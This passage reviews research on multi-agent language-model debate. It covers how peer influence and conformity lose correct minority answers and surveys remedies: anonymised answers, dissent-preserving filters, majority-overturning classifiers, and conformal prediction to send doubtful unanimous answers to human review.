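Among people, anonymity protects junior members from senior ones. Copies of a model have no rank, but the experiments on group identity showed that labels can still affect how they treat an answer. In debate, the most basic label marks whether an answer is the agent's own or its peer's.

Choi and colleagues removed the labels identifying which answer was the agent's own. Their ordinary prompt presents one answer as the agent's most recent opinion and the other as another agent's, while the anonymous version calls them "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2". With Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions, the percentage drop in harmful changes (from a correct answer to a wrong one) was 4.3 times the drop in beneficial changes (from wrong to correct). When copies of the model debate in pairs, a correct agent should face a wrong peer about as often as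 a wrong agent faces a correct one. Hiding the labels therefore improves this model's individual accuracy unless beneficial changes were originally more than 4.3 times as frequent as harmful ones.

Llama-3.1-8B still favored one of the two answers when they were anonymous. On the same medical questions, it adopted its peer's answer 15 percentage points more often than it kept its own when it could see the labels, but kept its own 16 points more often when it couldn't. The agent's own answer came first in the anonymous prompts that the paper prints, so the order may have affected its choice. Shuffling the answers would test this.

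Even when answers are anonymous, agents can still see how many others gave the same one. Bertolotti and Mari consider the bandwagon effect negligible among model agents because none has a stronger personality than the rest. But Shu's judges saw unnamed verdicts in random order, and nearly all the panels were still unanimous after one round. The Opus agent with the correct ransom estimate also did not know who its peers were. It gave way because its number was far from theirs, which is what Delphi feedback is designed to show members.

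Nor can anonymity correct errors that copies share before they exchange anything. Suppose that a model's estimates are 20 too high on average, and that each copy's estimate varies independently around that level with a standard deviation of 10. The typical (root-mean-square) error is then

√(20² + 10²) ≈ 22.4 for one estimate

√(20² + 10² ÷ 5) ≈ 20.5 for the average of five

If feedback brings all five copies to their average, the error stays at 20.5 while the spread falls to zero. A user then no longer sees the disagreement that might have prompted them to check the estimate.

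Using different models helps only when their errors differ. In the ransomware study, the GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 panels gave very different estimates of the number of attackers, but most agents on both panels misread the ransom question in the same way. A combined panel would have started with two correct readings out of ten, and its median would still have been about $180,000.

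## Ways to keep correct dissent in the group's answer

A correct minority answer can be lost when its holder abandons it during discussion or when the group's answers are combined. The one Opus agent that read the ransom question correctly gave up its estimate after a round of feedback, and the panel's median would not have reflected that estimate anyway. Some remedies limit which questions agents discuss, some change what agents read, and others re-examine the result afterwards.

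### Discussing only disputed questions

Recording the initial answers takes almost no extra work, because the agents write them anyway. The record shows who disagreed, even after discussion has made the group unanimous. It also preserves the close votes that an outside check can correct. In Shu's panels, these votes had disappeared after two rounds.

A system can also compare the initial answers and start a discussion only if they differ. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HCP-MAD*, built one around two different models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B:

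1. Both models answer alone. If they agree, the system returns their answer.
2. Otherwise they read each other's reasoning and revise. They stop when they agree, when they reach the limit on rounds, or when they twice in a row swap answers or repeat the same conflicting ones.
3. If they still disagree, five more agents vote. Some answer from scratch and the others read a summary of the debate. The votes of the first group count for more if that group is unanimous.

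The table shows where the MMLU questions ended up.

| Settled by | Share of questions (%) | Correct (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agreement | 80.1 | 92.2 | 980 |
| Debate | 14.3 | 64.3 | 5,695 |
| Vote | 5.6 | 62.2 | 6,736 |

Stopping when the two models initially agreed halved token use, from 3,951 to 1,977 per question, and lowered accuracy only from 86.4% to 86.3%. This rule accepts every wrong answer on which the models initially agree. About 8% of the agreed answers were wrong, and these made up nearly half of the system's errors. But debate would probably not have corrected many of them, since accuracy hardly changed when the rule was off.

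Across six benchmarks, the system averaged 82.5% accuracy and used 2,137 tokens per question. Debate among copies of Qwen scored 79.0% with 6,111 tokens, and a vote among Qwen's answers scored 78.1% with 1,376. The main comparison omits a vote over answers from both models, which is important because Ferreira and colleagues found that such votes slightly beat debate. Using two models mattered, since accuracy on MMLU fell to 82.8% when Liu and colleagues replaced the pair with copies of one model.

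They also tried skipping the debate and going straight to a vote when the agents disagreed. Accuracy fell to 83.6% on MMLU but rose slightly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 54.0% to 54.6%. The two versions tested on MMLU may have differed in more than the debate, because the one without it used an average of 6,609 tokens per question. If four-fifths of the questions had still ended after about 980 tokens, the rest would have needed about 29,000 each.

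### Filtering what agents read

Once a discussion starts, agents in the minority usually read several messages that repeat the majority's answer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this repetition in *Hear Both Sides*. Before each round, another model reads all the responses and picks those that differ most from one another and from the majority answer. The system forwards only these, unedited. It also tells each agent the majority answer and how confident each peer's model was, measured by the probabilities of the words in its answer.

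On one arithmetic problem, two agents answered 117 and one correctly answered 124. The group kept 117 in ordinary debate but reached 124 with the filter. The table gives average accuracy over six question sets for groups of four copies of the same model.

| Model | Vote over initial answers | Ordinary debate | Debate with majority answer shown | Debate with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9 | 52.9 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
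| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4 | 54.3 | 57.3 | 64.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.7 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5 | 68.9 | 68.1 | 71.1 |

The filter beats voting by 1.1 to 6.0 points, but the comparison favors debate. Each debate score is the better of two rounds, and picking the better round requires knowing the answers. With two revisions, debate also uses twelve responses plus the filter's own calls, while the vote used four.

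It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from protecting dissent. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-3B scored 46.3% with ordinary debate and 79.7% with the filter. When Nguyen and colleagues set the filter to keep similar answers instead of differing ones, the model still scored 73.0%. Shorter prompts, or the other information added to them, may therefore explain most of the improvement on that task.

In tests on arithmetic and formal logic, the filter removed 6% to 32% of messages with four agents and 23% to 32% with eight. Running the filter made responses take 3% to 14% longer.

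### Using the majority answer

As the table shows, telling agents the majority answer without filtering any messages helped the two smaller models and slightly hurt the other two. An agent that knows the majority answer may check it more carefully or simply adopt it, and the average scores do not show which happened. When each agent read only some of its peers' messages, all four models gained, by 0.6 to 1.8 points.

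Choi and colleagues proved that discussion leaves the average belief unchanged in their model, then looked for ways to make correct answers more persuasive than wrong ones. They tried two variants of debate that give the majority even more influence. In one, agents keep their answer if it matches the majority's, and in the other they can adopt the majority's answer. Both variants performed better than ordinary debate.

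These variants work when the initial majority is usually right, because they prevent the discussion from breaking it up. When the majority is wrong, they make it harder for the one agent with the right answer to persuade anyone.

Choi and colleagues also tested an ideal case that locks in correct answers, so that an agent can only improve. The constant rates used earlier show how much this helps. If agents correct 20% of their wrong answers in each round and change 10% of their correct answers to wrong ones, a group that starts at 60% accuracy moves to 62% after one round. If they keep all their correct answers, accuracy reaches 68% after one round and 74.4% after two, and keeps rising. But the system has to know which answers are correct to lock them in, so this case only shows how much debate could gain by preventing harmful changes. Some early results on self-correction also depended on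 the answer key.

### Assigning a dissenter

If a group agrees too quickly, its designer can instruct one agent to object. This ensures that the group considers an alternative, which may help when all the agents would otherwise make the same tempting mistake. Liang and colleagues' debates used such an agent and did best when the demand for disagreement was moderate. On hidden-profile tasks, however, an adversarial agent helped GPT-4.1 and badly hurt Gemini-2.5-Flash.

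These results are mixed partly because an assigned objection contains less information than a voluntary one. If an agent would normally object to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, its objection triples the odds that the answer is wrong. If it is told to object every time, its objection doesn't change the odds. Its peers then have to rely entirely on the quality of its argument, and a model can write a plausible argument for a wrong answer. Telling an agent to object is more likely to help when its peers can check its argument.

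### Overturning the majority after the debate

If a correct agent keeps its answer through the whole debate, a system can still recover that answer by overruling the majority vote. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debate 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. After two revisions, the agents were still split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of these.

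The researchers then compared several ways of deciding when to side with the minority. In one, GPT-4o read the whole debate and decided the answer. Another used a gate, a small classifier made of decision trees, which estimated the probability that the minority was right and overturned the majority only if that estimate exceeded a cut-off. The gate used 22 features of the debate, such as how often agents changed position, whether the minority introduced new arguments, and how many endorsements each side received. GPT-4o supplied eight of these, including a score for each side's reasoning.

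| Method | Majorities overturned rightly | Overturned wrongly | Change in overall accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 |
| Cut-off on GPT-4o's reasoning scores alone | 7 | 3 | +0.2 |
| Trained gate | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |

GPT-4o's "wrong" decisions may have lowered accuracy less than the table suggests. The 511 cases in the first row are all those in which the minority was wrong, but on a question with several options the majority can be wrong too. Replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged.

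He and colleagues blame its losses on blind spots that it shares with the debating models. Another possible explanation is that the minority was wrong about 2.9 times as often as it was right, so overturning the majority improves accuracy only if the method is more than 2.9 times as likely to side with a correct minority as with a wrong one. GPT-4o sided with 40% of the correct minorities and 18% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 2.2. It could tell them apart to some extent, but not well enough to improve on the majority's answers. The gate sided with only 22% of the correct minorities but with less than 2% of the wrong ones, a ratio of nearly 13.

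The gate's use of a cut-off for overturning the majority may therefore matter more than the fact that it is not a language model. GPT-4o's reasoning scores also suggest this, since they caused no overall loss when combined with a cut-off. A fairer comparison would ask GPT-4o for a probability too, and let it overturn the majority only when that probability is above a tuned cut-off.

The gate's gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose a separate cut-off for each benchmark using the same predictions on which they measured the gain. A single cut-off for all six benchmarks, chosen the same way, gained 1.1 points. He and colleagues acknowledge that some of their samples are very small, with only 33 divided debates for one benchmark. The method also needs divided debates with known answers for training, and a GPT-4o call for each new debate. Without GPT-4o's eight features,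 the gain fell only to 1.4 points.

Telling an agent to resist conformity also carries a risk, because the gate treats an agent that holds its position as convincing whether or not it is right. GPT-4o-mini, which had this role, was the minority in six of the nine cases where the gate wrongly overturned the majority.

### Referring doubtful answers to a person

A gate of this kind has no effect once the agents are unanimous. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, tried to identify unanimous answers that a person should check. Their agents, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, answered questions with up to ten options each, from eight MMLU-Pro subjects. The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 of 4,158 test questions. They had reached a wrong consensus on 14.2% of these after one revision and on 23.9% after three.

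Despite this increase, the majority vote became more accurate in all eight subjects over the same rounds. But as the agents converged, many of the remaining errors became unanimous, so a system that relied on agreement would have acted on them.

The proposed safeguard uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of plausible answers instead of one. It works as follows:

1. Each agent writes a probability for every option, and the system averages these across the agents.
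2. On a set of calibration questions with known answers, the system calculates an error score for each question: 1 minus the average probability of the correct option.
3. It ranks the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (*n* + 1) × 0.95, rounded up, where *n* is the number of calibration questions. Call this score *q*.
4. For a new question, it keeps every option whose average probability is at least 1 − *q*.
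5. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them. If none remains, a person reviews the whole question.

With 99 calibration questions, *q* is the 95th smallest score. If *q* is 0.90, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 10%. When the agents give 80% to A, 15% to B and 5% to C, it keeps A and B and sends the question to a person. When they give 95% to A, it answers A.

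If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the set contains the right answer at least 95% of the time, however badly the agents judge their own confidence. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and the correct option stays in the set in 95 of them. The guarantee is an average over all questions, so fewer than 95% of single-option sets may be right, and the method may miss more than 5% of wrong consensuses. The guarantee does not hold if the system stops the debate as soon as only one option is left.

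586 questions ended in a wrong consensus, including 117 that had started with one. The method kept more than one option on 81.9% of the 586. The table compares it with a much simpler rule, which refers a question to a person if the leading option's average probability is below 95%.

| Subject | Wrong consensuses flagged, conformal (%) | Correct ones flagged, conformal (%) | Wrong consensuses flagged, simple rule (%) | Correct ones flagged, simple rule (%) |
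|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 81.9 | 31.9 | 79.4 | 26.8 |
| Law | 97.5 | 95.9 | 88.3 | 75.3 |
| Mathematics | 11.4 | 0.6 | 60.0 | 6.3 |

Overall, a person would have had to check about 39% of the unanimous answers. The error rate among the rest would have fallen from 14.6% to about 4%. In law, the method flagged almost everything. To reach 95% coverage there, it had to keep any option with a probability of at least 0.3%, which left an average of seven options.

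The conformal method was weakest in mathematics. Wang and colleagues explain that the agents put so much probability on one option that no other option came close, even when they were wrong. The 95% target also contributed, because the group was already right on about 94% of the mathematics questions and its leading option alone nearly met the target. The method kept a second option only if its probability was at least 26%, which is rare when the agents agree. The agents' probabilities still gave some warning of errors, since the simple rule flagged 21 of the 35 wrong consensuses in mathematics, while the conformal method flagged four. Calibrating a method to include the right answer 95% of the time does not ensure that it flags the remaining errors.

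Wang and colleagues acknowledge that simple rules find about as many wrong consensuses overall as the conformal method. The conformal method adds the guarantee and a shortlist for the reviewer, but it needs a set of questions with known answers.

Flagging every question on which the agents initially disagreed would have been nearly as useful as the conformal method. It would have caught 469 of the 586 wrong consensuses (80%), but it would also have flagged between 39% and 44% of the correct ones, somewhat more than the conformal method did. It needs no probabilities or calibration, and the system could apply it before the debate starts.

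### Telling good influence from bad

Making agents harder to influence does not solve the problem, because peer influence also corrects their errors. When Hao and colleagues instructed agents to change their answers only for a concrete reason, the agents made fewer beneficial changes as well as fewer harmful ones. If the agents in the earlier example become half as easy to influence, their correction rate falls to 10% and their loss rate to 5%. Accuracy still moves towards 66.7%, but half as fast. A group that starts at 80% accuracy loses two percentage points in the next round instead of four, and a group that starts at 50% gains 2.5 instead of five.

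Anonymity helps only if it blocks more bad influence than good, as it did for Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions. Training can also block good influence. A model rewarded only for resisting wrong peers could earn that reward by ignoring all peers, so its training would also need cases in which the peers are right. Both kinds of case matter because a model can resist correct majorities nearly as much as wrong ones, as Llama3.1-70B did in Weng and colleagues' results.

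A check from outside the discussion can separate the two kinds of influence because its result does not depend on how many agents support an answer. A test can run a proposed program, and a proof checker can verify each step of a formal proof. When five independent agents are each right 30% of the time on a question with two possible answers, their vote is right only about 16% of the time, but a perfect check would find a correct answer whenever at least one agent had proposed it:

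1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832, or 83.2%

With a perfect check, the agents would not have to discuss anything. If there were only two possible answers, the check could settle the question by testing both, so its value is clearer on open-ended problems, where agents must first produce a solution. On such problems, 15 independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, would include at least one correct solution 99.5% of the time. Discussion is worthwhile only if it produces solutions that further independent attempts would miss. If the agents share an error, more attempts help less, and a check can reject their answer but cannot supply a better one.

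Real checks are also incomplete, and Shu's check was usually wrong when it overruled panels after the debate. Agents can partly check a factual claim against a retrieved document, as in Pitre and colleagues' experiments, but the document may be wrong or the agents may misread it. For a forecast or a disputed point of law, there may be nothing to check the answer against when the group has to decide.
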